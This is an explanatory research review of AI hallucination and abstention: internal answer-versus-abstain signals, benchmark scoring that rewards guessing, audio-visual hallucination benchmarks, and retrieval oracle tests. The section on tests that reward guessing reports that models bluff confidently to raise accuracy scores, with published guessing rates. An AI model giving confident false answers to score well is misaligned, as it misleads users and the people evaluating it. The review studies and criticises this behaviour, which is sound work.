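If a model has information that it should abstain but answers anyway, something must outweigh that information. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that do this. They tested ten text models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on answerable and unanswerable questions. Some unanswerable questions had no definite answer, and others came with a passage that lacked the necessary information.

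Before a model writes its first token, it gives every possible token a score. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score among tokens that would begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among tokens that would begin an expression such as "I don't know":

margin = best score for answering − best score for abstaining

A margin of zero or more predicts that the model will answer. Predictions based on the margin matched what the models wrote 97.6% of the time. Margins were generally lower for unanswerable questions, so the models contained information about which questions they could not answer. But the margin was still zero or more for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

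The margin can be split into contributions from each component of the model. For example, if the earlier layers added 6 points and the later ones subtracted 3, the model would answer even though its later layers correctly favored abstaining. To find the components that matter, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each one and trained the gates to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. They then applied pressure to open or close every gate and noted which ones resisted, typically about 5%. Among the components with these gates, those that favored answering tended to be in earlier layers than those that favored abstaining.

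Strengthening either group had the expected effect, and each change had a cost:

| Change to the model | Answered when it should have abstained | Abstained when it should have answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Strengthen components for answering | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Strengthen components for abstaining | 19.7% | 41.5% |

Extreme amplification of the components for answering eliminated nearly all mistaken abstentions, but no amount of amplifying the components for abstaining did the same for mistaken answers. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the correction comes late and is often too weak. Brzezinka found a similar asymmetry in Gemma-4-12B with a second direction, this one for refusal itself and close to the output. Pushing against it halved refusals about unfamiliar athletes, but pushing along it did not make the model refuse questions about well-known ones.

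The components that push a model towards answering evidently also help it identify answerable questions. When Nguyen and colleagues removed these components, the models did not abstain more. Far more of them switched from abstaining to answering than the other way, and the margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions much less well.

These components contained enough information to support better choices. A small classifier given their contributions made the right choice 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own margins did. It also reduced mistaken abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%, so it did not improve simply by declining more questions.

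It is uncertain how far this applies to unfamiliar concepts. A question about a rare moth has an answer that the model has not learned, and Nguyen and colleagues explicitly exclude wrong answers to answerable questions. Their work shows that a model can answer even when it has evidence against answering. The studies of familiar and unfamiliar names are closer to the case of rare concepts, but they do not trace the whole process from the signal to the answer.

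### Learning to answer without knowing

Training gives a model reasons to produce false statements before anyone teaches it to hold a conversation. Kalai and colleagues show that this happens even if all the training text is true. Their argument turns a model into a true-or-false test. A trained model gives every possible statement a probability, so one can count a statement as true when its probability is above a certain threshold. Suppose that this test sees equal numbers of true and false statements and often fails to tell them apart. The model must then be giving too much probability to false statements, which means that it will sometimes produce them. Approximately,

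share of false output ≥ 2 × (error rate of the test) − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements, E is the number of erroneous ones, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are off at the threshold. For birthdays, there are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so V/E is very small. If the test got 20% of birthday statements wrong and δ was close to zero, at least about 40% of the birthdays the model produced would be false.

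Birthdays are hard for a model because nothing else about a person predicts the date, so the model has to have memorized it. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues estimate that the share of false answers after pretraining should be at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The names of many things in images are similarly arbitrary. A building's shape may suggest its age and region, but not its name.

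This bound concerns models that have only learned to imitate text. Later training could teach them to decline to answer. Developers usually then fine-tune the model on example questions with good answers, but some of those answers will contain facts that the model never learned. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) focuses on these examples.

Suppose a fine-tuning example asks where a rare moth lives and gives "Borneo" as the answer. If the model already has this fact stored, the example teaches it to use what it has stored. Otherwise, the easiest thing for it to learn is to answer questions about a moth's range with the name of a place. When a user later asks where another unfamiliar moth lives, the model names a place. If the example had given "I don't know" as the answer instead, the model could have learned to decline in such cases. On this account,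 whether a model answers or declines depends on the response that developers attach to questions beyond its knowledge.

Experiments on teaching models new facts offer partial support. Kalai and colleagues cite work by Gekhman and colleagues (2024) in which fine-tuning on new information first reduced hallucination and later increased it, so new facts in fine-tuning data are not harmful in every amount. Training on refusals also appears to help. Ferrando and colleagues quote Gemma 2's developers, who report that examples encouraging refusals improved the model's factual accuracy.

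The Polish models suggest that learning more about a subject does not by itself teach a model to decline to answer. PLLuM's developers trained existing models further on Polish text. The resulting models had a familiarity signal that followed popularity more closely than in the originals, yet the largest declined none of 1,600 questions. This fits the idea that models need specific training to turn unfamiliarity into abstention, though Brzezinka did not test that training directly.

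### Tests that reward guessing

Developers could train models to decline more often, but this would lower their scores on many benchmarks. These benchmarks usually give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess can never lower the score. A model with a 10% chance of guessing right scores 0.1 points on average if it guesses and 0 if it says "I don't know".

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, illustrate how accuracy scores reward guessing with two models that have the same knowledge. Model A responds "I don't know" when it is uncertain, while model B always guesses. Suppose that their knowledge covers 60 of 100 questions, and that B guesses 4 of the other 40 correctly. B scores 64 and A scores 60, although B gives 36 false answers and A gives none. A developer who chooses by accuracy will prefer B. The researchers compare models that guess to students who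 bluff in exams, and they argue that a few specialized hallucination tests cannot offset the many benchmarks that reward guessing. They want the main benchmarks to stop penalizing abstention.

The truthfulness score subtracts a point for each wrong answer, so a guess raises the expected total only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. The choice of score can change which of two models ranks higher, as it did for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 on WorldVQA.

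The arithmetic is indisputable, but it is harder to establish how much it influences developers, who also respond to users and can see the harm that false answers do. Leading models compete on many of the same tests but don't all guess at similar rates, which suggests that benchmark incentives alone don't determine how often a model guesses.

Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that compares AI models, launched a benchmark called AA-Omniscience with much the same complaint about existing tests. It asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and its main score deducts points for wrong answers. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, also reports a "hallucination rate":

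hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + declined)

The denominator excludes questions the model answered correctly. The rate therefore measures how often the model gave a wrong answer when it did not give the right one, not what share of its answers were wrong.

In autumn 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest guessing rate, at 4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon was at 11%. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports far higher rates for OpenAI's models, with GPT-6.2 Sol at 55% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%. Astra was also among the most accurate models on the benchmark, so frequent guessing does not imply poor knowledge.

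The published scores for Claude Fable 5.1 show the same pattern. It answered 68% of the questions correctly, more than any other model in the early November results, and had a net score of 46. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its description implies, Fable 5.1 got about 22% of all questions wrong. That is roughly 70% of the questions it did not answer correctly, a higher rate than Astra's. On the same assumption, Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% right and about 5% wrong.

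This measure can also mislead about the effect of retrieval. In the earlier example of 100 questions, the model without retrieval gave 30 wrong answers and declined 30 questions, so its rate would be 50%. With retrieval, it gave 35 wrong answers and declined 10, for a rate of 78%. The rate rose even though the truthfulness score doubled, partly because the model answered more questions correctly and the denominator excludes correct answers.

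In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. These figures come from an earlier version of the test with easier questions, so they cannot be compared with GPT-6.2 Astra's 59%. The drop suggests that developers can reduce frequent guessing without making a model less knowledgeable. The figures don't show what OpenAI changed or whether new tests influenced the change.

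### From names to pictures and sounds

The same formula gives much higher rates on WorldVQA, from 78% for GPT-5.1 to 99% for Gemini 3 Pro among the five models in the table above. These models are older and the questions are of a different kind, so the comparison does not show that pictures cause more guessing. But a low rate on text questions does not guarantee a low rate on photographs.

Kalai and colleagues' mathematical argument extends to models that take in pictures and sound, and the incentive to guess is the same whenever a test gives no credit for abstaining. The fine-tuning explanation could also apply to these models. If developers train a model to answer "Pale Tussock Moth" for a photograph whose details its image encoder cannot capture, the model may learn to produce a plausible species name for any moth. This is an inference from text models, and testing it would require training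 otherwise identical models with and without such examples.

The evidence about internal signals is the hardest to extend to images. Ferrando, Brzezinka, Nguyen and their colleagues all used written questions, so their experiments do not show whether an unfamiliar face or instrument activates the same directions as an unfamiliar name. Ferrando and colleagues read the signal at the last token of a name, where it was already strong by the middle layers. A photograph contains no such token, and Cohen and colleagues found that in LLaVA-1.5-7B the identity of a pictured entity reached the rest of the input only after the midpoint of the model's layers. A signal that depends on knowing who or what is in the picture might therefore arrive too late to affect the answer.

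Researchers could run a direct test on Gemma-4-12B, because it accepts pictures and sound as well as text. They could compute the familiarity direction from athletes' names, as Brzezinka did, and then measure it while the model processes photographs of athletes it can identify from a picture, only by name, or not at all. Steering along the direction would then show whether it also controls refusals about pictures. The same design would work with recordings of common, rare and synthetic instruments.

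The photographs of athletes known only by name would be especially informative, because many errors about pictured entities occur when a model has the relevant facts but misidentifies the subject. When a model mistakes Mukden Palace for the Forbidden City, it arrives at a very familiar name. A signal that responds to that name would mark the subject as known, and nothing inside the model would prompt it to decline to answer.

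## How do sound and picture mislead a model that takes in both?

A vision-audio model can also make mistakes by inferring sound from picture, or picture from sound. *Don't Let the Video Speak* (Baid, Xue and Grauman, 2026) gives the example of a video that shows a police car with its siren off, where the model still reports a siren. Police cars and sirens occur together so often in training videos that a model can answer many questions about sound correctly from the picture alone. The opposite error also occurs, as when someone speaks off-screen and the model describes that person as visible.

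### Sounds and objects that are absent

*AVHBench* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for both errors, with 5,302 yes-or-no questions about 2,136 videos and a captioning task. Some questions ask whether a visible object is making a sound, others ask whether an audible object is visible, and the rest ask whether the soundtrack fits the video. The right answer is yes for half of the questions. The researchers gave nearly half of the videos a soundtrack from another clip.

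The six models Kim and colleagues tested did badly. Video-LLaMA answered yes to every question about sounds and so scored 50%. The best model, PandaGPT, was right on 61.3% of the questions about sounds and 58.5% of those about visible objects. All six did better on the sound questions when the researchers removed the picture, by 1 to 20 points. But Kim and colleagues point out that the developers of several such models, including Video-LLaMA and PandaGPT, had used no audio data in training. We can therefore learn little from their failures about how a properly trained model weighs sound against pictures.

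Later models score higher. In *MAD*, Chung, Kim and colleagues (2026) report that VideoLLaMA2 answered 75.7% of the sound questions correctly and Qwen2.5-Omni 73.0%. The pictures may not be why the models miss the rest. In *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) removed the pictures, and accuracy on the sound questions fell slightly, from 75.6% to 73.0%. Accuracy should have risen if the pictures had been misleading the models.

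*The Curse of Multi-Modalities* (Leng and colleagues, 2025) separates two causes of such errors. One is overreliance on a single source, which may be the picture, the sound or the language model's learned patterns of which words go together. The other is a false association, where a model has learned that two things occur together and reports one whenever it finds the other. In the police car example, the model reports a siren because it associates sirens with police cars, and it relies too heavily on the picture to correct the error from the silent soundtrack. A model with the same association could still answer correctly by checking the sound.

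The benchmark pairs questions about things that are present with questions about things that are absent. Baid and colleagues list these scores for questions where the picture may mislead, and for questions about associations between sounds and words, which come without a picture:

| Model | Picture may mislead: present things confirmed | Picture may mislead: absent things rejected | Sound only: present things confirmed | Sound only: absent things rejected |
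|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.0% | 36.5% | 88.5% | 39.5% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 91.0% | 56.5% | 95.0% | 53.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 95.0% | 56.5% | 92.0% | 78.0% |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 82.0% | 64.5% | 85.5% | 85.5% |

Gemini 1.5 Flash wrongly confirmed about 60% of absent things even without a picture to mislead it, so some of what looks like visual influence may be a general tendency to answer yes. The picture seems to matter more for VideoLLaMA2, which rejected 85.5% of absent things from sound alone but only 64.5% when a picture could mislead it. This comparison is only approximate because the two sets of questions differ.

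Models also differ in which input they rely on too much. In tests by Chung and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Omni's lowest score was on questions that test overreliance on pictures (64.5%), while VideoLLaMA2's was on questions that test overreliance on language (68.8%).

### Where the sound is lost

A model may ignore a sound because it never encoded the sound, or because the encoded information did not reach its answer. To find out which, Selvakumar and colleagues took 500 short clips and replaced the soundtracks of half of them with ones that clashed with the picture. They asked the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni to describe the picture and sound in each clip. A second language model scored how well each description matched the actual sounds.

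The average score was 60% for the ordinary clips and 23% for the swapped ones. One swapped clip showed a helicopter over a city, with a crying baby and a child's voice on the soundtrack. The model described the helicopter's sound as "clear and distinct", although it also mentioned a child speaking.

To look for the missing sounds inside the model, the researchers next took its internal vectors at the positions of the sound tokens and converted them into words with the model's own output layer. The last five layers produced words such as "drill", "engine" and "horse", some of them in Chinese. By this measure, 61.4% of the sound information was present in the model. For MiniCPM-o 2.6, 75.4% was present in the model, while 22.1% appeared in its descriptions.

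These figures exaggerate the loss somewhat, because the descriptions lost marks for invented sounds, while the score for the internal words measured only how many of the real sounds they covered. An experiment that changed the model's processing is more convincing. The researchers prevented the words of the answer from drawing on the picture in nine neighboring layers at a time. When they did this in the final layers, the score for sound on swapped clips improved by about 50% in relative terms. Blocking the sound instead reduced the score by up to about 50%. VideoLLaMA 2.1 also improved a great deal without the picture, and MiniCPM-o 2.6 improved less.

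The model therefore encodes the sound but loses that information late in processing, when the picture outweighs it in forming the answer. Cohen and colleagues found a similar problem with photographs, where a model could have a fact stored but fail to use it in time.

The problem is hard to detect in ordinary clips. When the researchers blocked the sound in these clips, the model's descriptions of the audio got only about 10% worse, presumably because it could guess most of the sounds from the picture.

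Selvakumar and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from training dominated by pictures. To test this, they gave the same videos and Qwen2.5-Omni's answer so far to Qwen2.5-VL, a related model that does not take in audio, and had it predict the next word. For 85% of the words about sound, Qwen2.5-Omni's word was among Qwen2.5-VL's top three predictions. This is suggestive, but the earlier words of an answer make the next one easier to predict, and half of the clips had soundtracks that matched the picture.

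### Making the answer depend on the soundtrack

If pictures crowd out sound, giving a model more pictures should make its answers about sound less accurate. Baid and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on AVHBench's sound questions fell from 76.8% to 74.0% as they gave it more frames of each video. However, adding sound raised accuracy on the questions about visible objects from 61.5% to 77.2%.

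The fall is small, and it conflicts with the result of removing the picture altogether, so pictures probably have only a modest effect on this benchmark. The rise is harder to explain. The object in these questions is audible whether or not it is visible, so hearing it does not reveal the answer. Perhaps the model handles silent video poorly.

To make a model use the soundtrack, Baid and colleagues trained it on clips with swapped audio. They began with 5,000 captioned videos and had GPT-5 split each caption into what one could see and what one could hear. They then built two kinds of comparison. Suppose that a video of a police car now has birdsong as its soundtrack:

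- When the prompt asks what the model hears, it should prefer "birds are chirping" to "a police car drives past".
- The video's original caption, which mentions a siren, should be more probable with the original soundtrack than with the birdsong.

With ordinary clips, a model could learn to give the right description of the sound by looking at the picture. The swap removes that shortcut. The training method, direct preference optimization, adjusts the model to reduce this quantity:

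loss = −log σ(β × [log(p₊ ÷ r₊) − log(p₋ ÷ r₋)])

Here p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the model gives to the preferred and rejected cases, and r₊ and r₋ are the probabilities it gave before training. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls when the preferred case gains more probability than the rejected one. The researchers used this loss to train VideoLLaMA2, changing only the connector between its audio encoder and its language model. Training took about three hours on one processor.

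Training raised accuracy on AVHBench's sound questions from 74.0% to 79.9%. The published precision and recall imply that the model reported about 41% of absent sounds as present before training and about 23% afterwards. But it also missed more of the sounds that were present, about 17% instead of 12%. The training thus made the model less likely to report sounds overall, as well as better at distinguishing present sounds from absent ones.

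The trained model also described swapped soundtracks better, and its score for overlap with reference captions rose from 13.1 to 30.6. It still failed to report a brief clink of coins, and in one caption it described a packaged sandwich only as crumpling plastic. An earlier method that adds noise to the sound or picture, instead of swapping the soundtrack, reached 78.4% on the same questions, so the swap may account for only a small part of the gain.

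Chung and colleagues intervene while the model writes its answer and leave its weights unchanged. Their method, modality-adaptive decoding, first asks the model whether a question requires the audio, the video or both, and turns its response into a weight w for each option. It then checks how much each possible next word depends on the relevant input:

adjusted score = score + γw × (score − score with that input corrupted)

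The constant γ sets the strength of the correction and was 2.5 in the tests. Suppose the audio has a weight w of 0.8 for a question about a siren, so γw is 2. "Yes" scores 3 with or without clear audio, so its score does not change. "No" scores 2.5 with clear audio and 1.5 with corrupted audio, so its adjusted score is 2.5 + 2 × (2.5 − 1.5) = 4.5, and the model answers no. The full method combines four such comparisons, so the model has to process four versions of the input at every step.

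On the questions from *The Curse of Multi-Modalities*, this raised VideoLLaMA2's accuracy from 73.5% to 81.3% and Qwen2.5-Omni's from 72.7% to 81.4%. With equal weights for every question, VideoLLaMA2 already reached 79.4%, so most of its gain did not depend on choosing the right sense.

### When speech overrides the picture

Speech can mislead a model about what is visible. *SVHalluc* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,405 questions about cooking videos, in which people often talk about ingredients that are not in view or steps that come later.

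When the researchers removed the speech, Qwen3-Omni's accuracy on questions about whether a certain object was visible rose from 79.5% to 84.9%. Accuracy rose more, from 74.3% to 87.1%, on questions about whether invented events were visible. These events combined an action from the speech with an object from the picture, or the reverse. Spoken words can therefore override pictures, much as written text can.

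Qwen3-Omni transcribed speech accurately but had more trouble relating it to the video. Its transcripts differed from those of a dedicated speech recognizer by only about 9%. When Zhang and colleagues asked it whether the speech described the events on screen, it answered yes for every matching clip and nearly every mismatched one, for an accuracy of 55.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 93.1% on the same questions.

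Even Gemini had trouble with timing. When asked whether the events a speaker described came before, during or after the speech, it was right 53.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Qwen3-Omni did no better than guessing, and giving it a written transcript barely helped. On questions about what was happening on screen while someone described a different step, the transcript lowered Qwen3-Omni's accuracy from 61.8% to 49.7%.

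### Familiar things, unfamiliar sounds

Nearly all of these results concern common things. The siren missing from the police car video is a familiar sound, and the missing barking dogs in AVHBench and frying pans in the cooking videos are familiar too. The two benchmarks from 2025, the swapped clips and SVHalluc therefore measure whether a model reports ordinary sounds and objects that are missing, not how it handles an unfamiliar concept.

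A model may need to be familiar with a concept to make some of these errors. It can only report a nonexistent siren when it sees a police car if it has learned that the two go together. If it has never encountered a hurdy-gurdy, it has no typical sound to add. But it might mistake the instrument for a violin, the nearest familiar thing, and report hearing one. An error in recognizing the image would then cause the model to hallucinate a sound. This combination of two known errors is plausible, but these benchmarks do not test for it.

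Research on music does not fill the gap either. *Music Hallucination in Audio-Language Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on music without pictures. It left out invented composers and release dates and checked only what one can hear, such as voices, instruments, tempo, key and mood. In free descriptions, 46% to 61% of the checkable claims about vocals were wrong, depending on the model, even though singing is a familiar sound.

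The same models answered 76% to 90% of direct questions about vocals correctly, so they often invented or overlooked singing even though they could judge vocals correctly when asked. Most of the evidence comes from a voice detector, which is imperfect at detecting singing but agreed with human experts on 92% of clear cases. Errors about musical key look more like an inability to hear the difference. Qwen2.5-Omni identified the key in 68.6% of clips, Gemini 3 Pro in 29.3% and GPT-4o in 8.1%.

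*XModBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is more relevant to the question of rarity. It presents the same four-choice question through different senses. Some questions require a model to identify a singer from a portrait or a song, a film from its poster or its trailer's audio, a genre from an album cover or a piece of music, or an instrument from its picture or its sound. The table shows accuracy when the answer options are in text, where guessing would give 25%.

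| Model | Singers, films and genres from sound | Singers, films and genres from pictures | Instruments from sound | Instruments from pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.3% | 95.1% | 47.8% | 97.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62.3% | 90.3% | 30.9% | 98.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 83.0% | 83.2% | 69.4% | 91.8% |
| VideoLLaMA 2 | 42.9% | 76.9% | 75.9% | 89.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized almost every instrument by sight but fewer than half by ear, so a concept can be familiar to a model through one sense but not another. The model did very well at recognizing singers, films and genres by sound, perhaps because songs and trailers contain lyrics and dialogue. VideoLLaMA 2, in contrast, did better on instruments than on singers, films and genres. Wang and colleagues attribute gaps of this kind to the types of audio in each model's training data, which is likely but hard to confirm without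 access to that data.

Matching a sound to a picture was even harder. Given a recording of a didgeridoo, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right name from a list but not the right photograph. On questions about singers, films and genres, Qwen2.5-Omni chose the right answer from sound 83.0% of the time when the options were written, but 59.2% of the time when they were pictures.

Adding the matching sound to a picture did not reliably improve accuracy. Across the whole benchmark, it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 88.6% to 89.8% but lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 85.2% to 79.8%.

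Singers and films are named entities, like the buildings and species in image recognition tests, so these results are relevant to unfamiliar concepts. But the averages do not separate famous singers from obscure ones, and the models only had to choose among four options. The results show that recognition depends on whether the input is sound or image, but they do not show how quickly it declines as a sound becomes rarer.

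Blocking the picture helped Qwen2.5-Omni because the model had already encoded the sound of the drill or the horse. If an audio encoder cannot distinguish a hurdy-gurdy from a violin, blocking the picture would not recover the difference, and the model would need more training on such sounds or outside help.

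## How much does retrieval help when it finds the right entry?

Retrieval can fail because the search returns the wrong entry, or because the model answers wrongly even when given the right one. To separate these failures, researchers use an oracle test, in which they skip the search and give the model the correct article or entity. The score estimates how well the model would do with a perfect search, and the gap between it and the score with an ordinary search is how much search errors lower performance.

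### The first oracle tests

*Encyclopedic VQA* (Mensink, Uijlings and colleagues, 2023) contains 221,000 questions about species and landmarks, each paired with up to five photographs. The questions do not name their subjects, so a system asked who founded "this monastery" has to identify the building before it can look anything up. The benchmark includes two million Wikipedia articles. As *Ground Then Rank* (2026) notes, the benchmark's design ensures that a system can answer each question once it has the right article.

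Mensink and colleagues tested PaLM and GPT-3, which received only text, and PaLI, which also received the photograph. For the ordinary search, they sent the photograph to Google Lens, which compares it with images from the web to suggest an entity, and then fetched the article on that entity. The table shows accuracy on questions that can be answered from a single article.

| What the model received with the question | PaLM | GPT-3 | PaLI |
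|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 19.7% | 15.5% | 13.0% |
| Correct name | 31.0% | 26.9% | 16.7% |
| Article found with Google Lens | 48.0% | 44.9% | 21.4% |
| Correct article | 78.4% | 77.4% | 29.7% |
| Correct section of the article | 87.0% | 82.1% | 48.8% |

Giving PaLM the correct article raised its accuracy by almost 59 points, but giving it the correct name raised accuracy by only 11. These questions ask for details such as the year a lighthouse was automated, which a model may not have stored even if it can identify the lighthouse. PaLI gained much less from the same articles, so a good entry is of limited use to a model that processes long text poorly.

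Google Lens led to the right article for 47.4% of the questions. PaLM answered 77.7% of those correctly and 21.2% of the others. Its overall accuracy follows from these figures and the retrieval recall, r:

accuracy = r × accuracy when found + (1 − r) × accuracy when missed

0.474 × 77.7% + 0.526 × 21.2% = 48.0%

If the search had always found the right article and PaLM had still answered 77.7% of questions correctly, its accuracy would have been about 30 points higher. It would have answered the other 22% incorrectly despite having the right article. At these rates, raising recall by ten points would add nearly six points of accuracy.

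PaLM's accuracy after a failed search was close to its accuracy with no search, so wrong articles apparently did little damage. But PaLM could not see the photograph, so it had no identification of its own for a wrong article to override. A multimodal model that already recognizes the building could lose more accuracy, because a wrong article might override its correct identification.

*Can Pre-trained Vision and Language Models Answer Visual Information-Seeking Questions?* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a similar benchmark, InfoSeek. It has 8,931 questions written by people and about 1.3 million generated from Wikidata, a public database of facts. In the paper's retrieval system, CLIP picked the most likely entities from 100,000 Wikipedia entries, and a small text model called FiD read passages from the top five articles.

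| System | Generated questions | Questions written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Best model without retrieval (PaLI-X) | 22.1% | 10.8% |
| FiD with entities chosen by CLIP | 19.3% | 18.2% |
| FiD with the correct entity | 52.0% | 45.6% |

CLIP identified the correct entity only 22.2% of the time. With a search this poor, retrieval did slightly worse than PaLI-X on the generated questions, though better on those written by people. Giving FiD the correct entity more than doubled its accuracy on both sets. It still got about half of the questions wrong, so better recognition alone would not have fixed those errors.

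### Systems of 2025 and 2026

Later systems do more to prepare the search and filter its results. *Knowledge-based Visual Question Answer with Multimodal Processing, Retrieval and Filtering* (2025) describes one, Wiki-PRF. Before searching, it can write a caption suited to the question, flip the picture, or crop it to the relevant object. After searching, it extracts the useful passages and gives them to the model that answers.

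*mKG-RAG* (Yuan, Ning and colleagues, 2026) turns the articles into knowledge graphs in advance. A multimodal model extracts entities and relations from each article's text and links them to matching regions of the article's pictures. For each question, the system embeds the question and photograph together and finds the ten nearest articles. It merges their graphs, selects the ten entities and relations closest to the query, and adds relevant neighbors one step away. The answering model receives these along with the passages they came from.

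| System and benchmark | Without retrieval | With retrieval | With retrieval and further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| mKG-RAG, Encyclopedic-VQA | 16.0% | 26.1% | 36.3% |
| mKG-RAG, InfoSeek | 8.6% | 32.1% | 40.5% |
| Wiki-PRF, Encyclopedic-VQA | 20.3% | 28.6% | 36.0% |
| Wiki-PRF, InfoSeek | 23.7% | 39.5% | 42.8% |

The third column is the fairer measure of what retrieval adds, because neither study trained a model in the same way without retrieval. Yuan and colleagues added mKG-RAG to ten models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and each became more accurate on Encyclopedic-VQA, by 5.8 to 11.2 points.

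The graph itself also seems to matter. When Yuan and colleagues searched plain pieces of text from the retrieved articles instead of the graph, accuracy fell from 36.3% to 28.2% on Encyclopedic-VQA and from 40.5% to 33.0% on InfoSeek. The system retrieved articles the same way in both cases, so the difference came from how it selected material within them.

The Wiki-PRF researchers ran an oracle test, in which the system is given the correct article. Yuan and colleagues did not. Wiki-PRF answered 65.8% of the questions correctly in this test. The researchers do not name the benchmark, but if it was InfoSeek, as in the neighboring results, the system scored 23 points lower with an ordinary search. That search returned the right article for 54.9% of InfoSeek questions.

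Another experiment with Wiki-PRF varied the size of the store but always included the right article. Accuracy on InfoSeek was 60.3% with 10,000 articles, 51.2% with 50,000 and 42.8% with 100,000. The right article was just as informative in the larger stores, but there were more articles that could be retrieved instead. According to *ReAG* (2025), InfoSeek's full store has about six million entries, but researchers usually test on 100,000. Published scores may therefore overstate how well these systems would do with all of Wikipedia.

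In mKG-RAG, the first search returned ten articles, which included the right one for only 46.2% of Encyclopedic-VQA questions. The rate was 78.0% on InfoSeek, but the system correctly answered only 40.5% of all InfoSeek questions. For at least 37% of them, then, it retrieved the right article and still gave an answer that was marked wrong. Some of those answers may have been correct but worded differently, since InfoSeek's scoring is stricter about wording than Encyclopedic-VQA's.

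*Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of both benchmarks, found a similar difference in difficulty. Searching by image ranked the right article first for 43.5% of InfoSeek questions but only 13.4% of Encyclopedic-VQA questions. In the audit, Wiki-PRF scored 48.6% on InfoSeek and 18.2% on Encyclopedic-VQA. The Encyclopedic-VQA score is about half of what Wiki-PRF's developers reported, so scores from different studies should be compared cautiously.

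*Beyond Visual Similarity* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that better retrieval produces better answers. It replaced the retriever in several existing systems and left the rest unchanged, which raised accuracy on InfoSeek by up to 9.3 points. Its best results set records of 54.7% on Encyclopedic-VQA and 50.8% on InfoSeek.

All these studies measured accuracy without counting abstentions separately, and some used prompts that discourage abstaining. *UniHEAR* (2026), for example, tells the model to use its own knowledge if the retrieved text does not contain the answer. If a system answers every question, each point of accuracy gained means one fewer wrong answer per hundred questions. On that assumption, retrieval greatly reduced hallucination in the broad sense, but even at the record scores, nearly half of the answers are wrong.

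### A knowledge graph of a game world

Wikipedia is in the training data of most language models, so a benchmark built on it may partly test stored knowledge. *Taming the Untamed* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a more specialized subject, the video game "Monster Hunter: World". Three experienced players built a knowledge graph of 22 monsters and their attacks, with video clips and written descriptions. The researchers then wrote 238 questions about other footage from the game and made sure the graph contained the knowledge needed to answer them.

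A typical question shows a monster called Rathian in the middle of an attack and asks which attack comes next. The answer lies along a path in the graph, from Rathian to the attack "Triple Rush" and from there to "Bite". A single multimodal model carries out the whole search, with a different prompt for each step:

1. It describes the footage in words.
2. It selects the monster at which the search will begin.
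3. It looks at the neighboring entries and chooses those that might help answer the question.
4. It checks whether each path so far contains enough information. If not, it returns to step 3 from the end of that path.
5. It answers the question using at most five of the paths it has found.

The researchers compared this search with two easier conditions. In one, the models searched using the players' written descriptions of the footage in the question and the clips in the graph. In the other, the models received both these descriptions and the correct path, making it an oracle test of perception and search.

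| Model | No graph | Own search | Search with human descriptions | Correct path and human descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.2% | 51.1% | 73.8% | 85.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.3% | 43.9% | 70.0% | 89.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.9% | 40.5% | 69.6% | 84.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 14.8% | 31.6% | 62.4% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Small | 11.4% | 11.8% | 35.9% | 64.6% |

GPT-4o gained 20 points from its own search, another 23 when given human descriptions of the footage, and another 12 when given the correct path. Its largest loss therefore came from misperceiving the footage. Misperception also harmed the search, because the model chose its path by comparing descriptions. It found 56% of the correct paths using its own descriptions and 70% using human ones.

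About 14% of GPT-4o's answers were still wrong when it had all the information it needed. In one case, it searched the graph itself and found the right path for a monster called Glavenus, but still gave the wrong attack. DeepSeek's small model hardly benefited from searching, so access to a good graph does not guarantee an improvement.

People benefited even more. A volunteer who had never played the games answered 3% of the questions correctly without the graph and 61% with it. An experienced player improved from 53% to 90%.

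The models had some help with the search because, by default, the question included the monster's name and hints about things that are hard to see, such as whether the monster was angry. Without the name and hints, GPT-4o started from the right monster only 52% of the time, and its accuracy with the graph fell from 51.1% to 27.3%. The main results therefore come partly from oracle-like conditions, and they most closely match the situation of a user who knows what is in the picture but needs facts about it.

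This study also measured accuracy rather than hallucination. GPT-4o graded the answers, and two experienced players agreed with about 93% of the grades they checked.

### Thirty fine-grained concepts

The largest gains come from a small naming test. Zha, Zhu and colleagues (2024), who built M²ConceptBase, collected 200 pictures of 30 concepts from their store, including a budgerigar, a guqin (a Chinese string instrument) and a cold welding machine. For each picture, the system found the most similar image in the store and told the model which concept that image showed.

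| Model | Named correctly without retrieval | Named correctly with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| VisualGLM | 12.0% | 35.0% |
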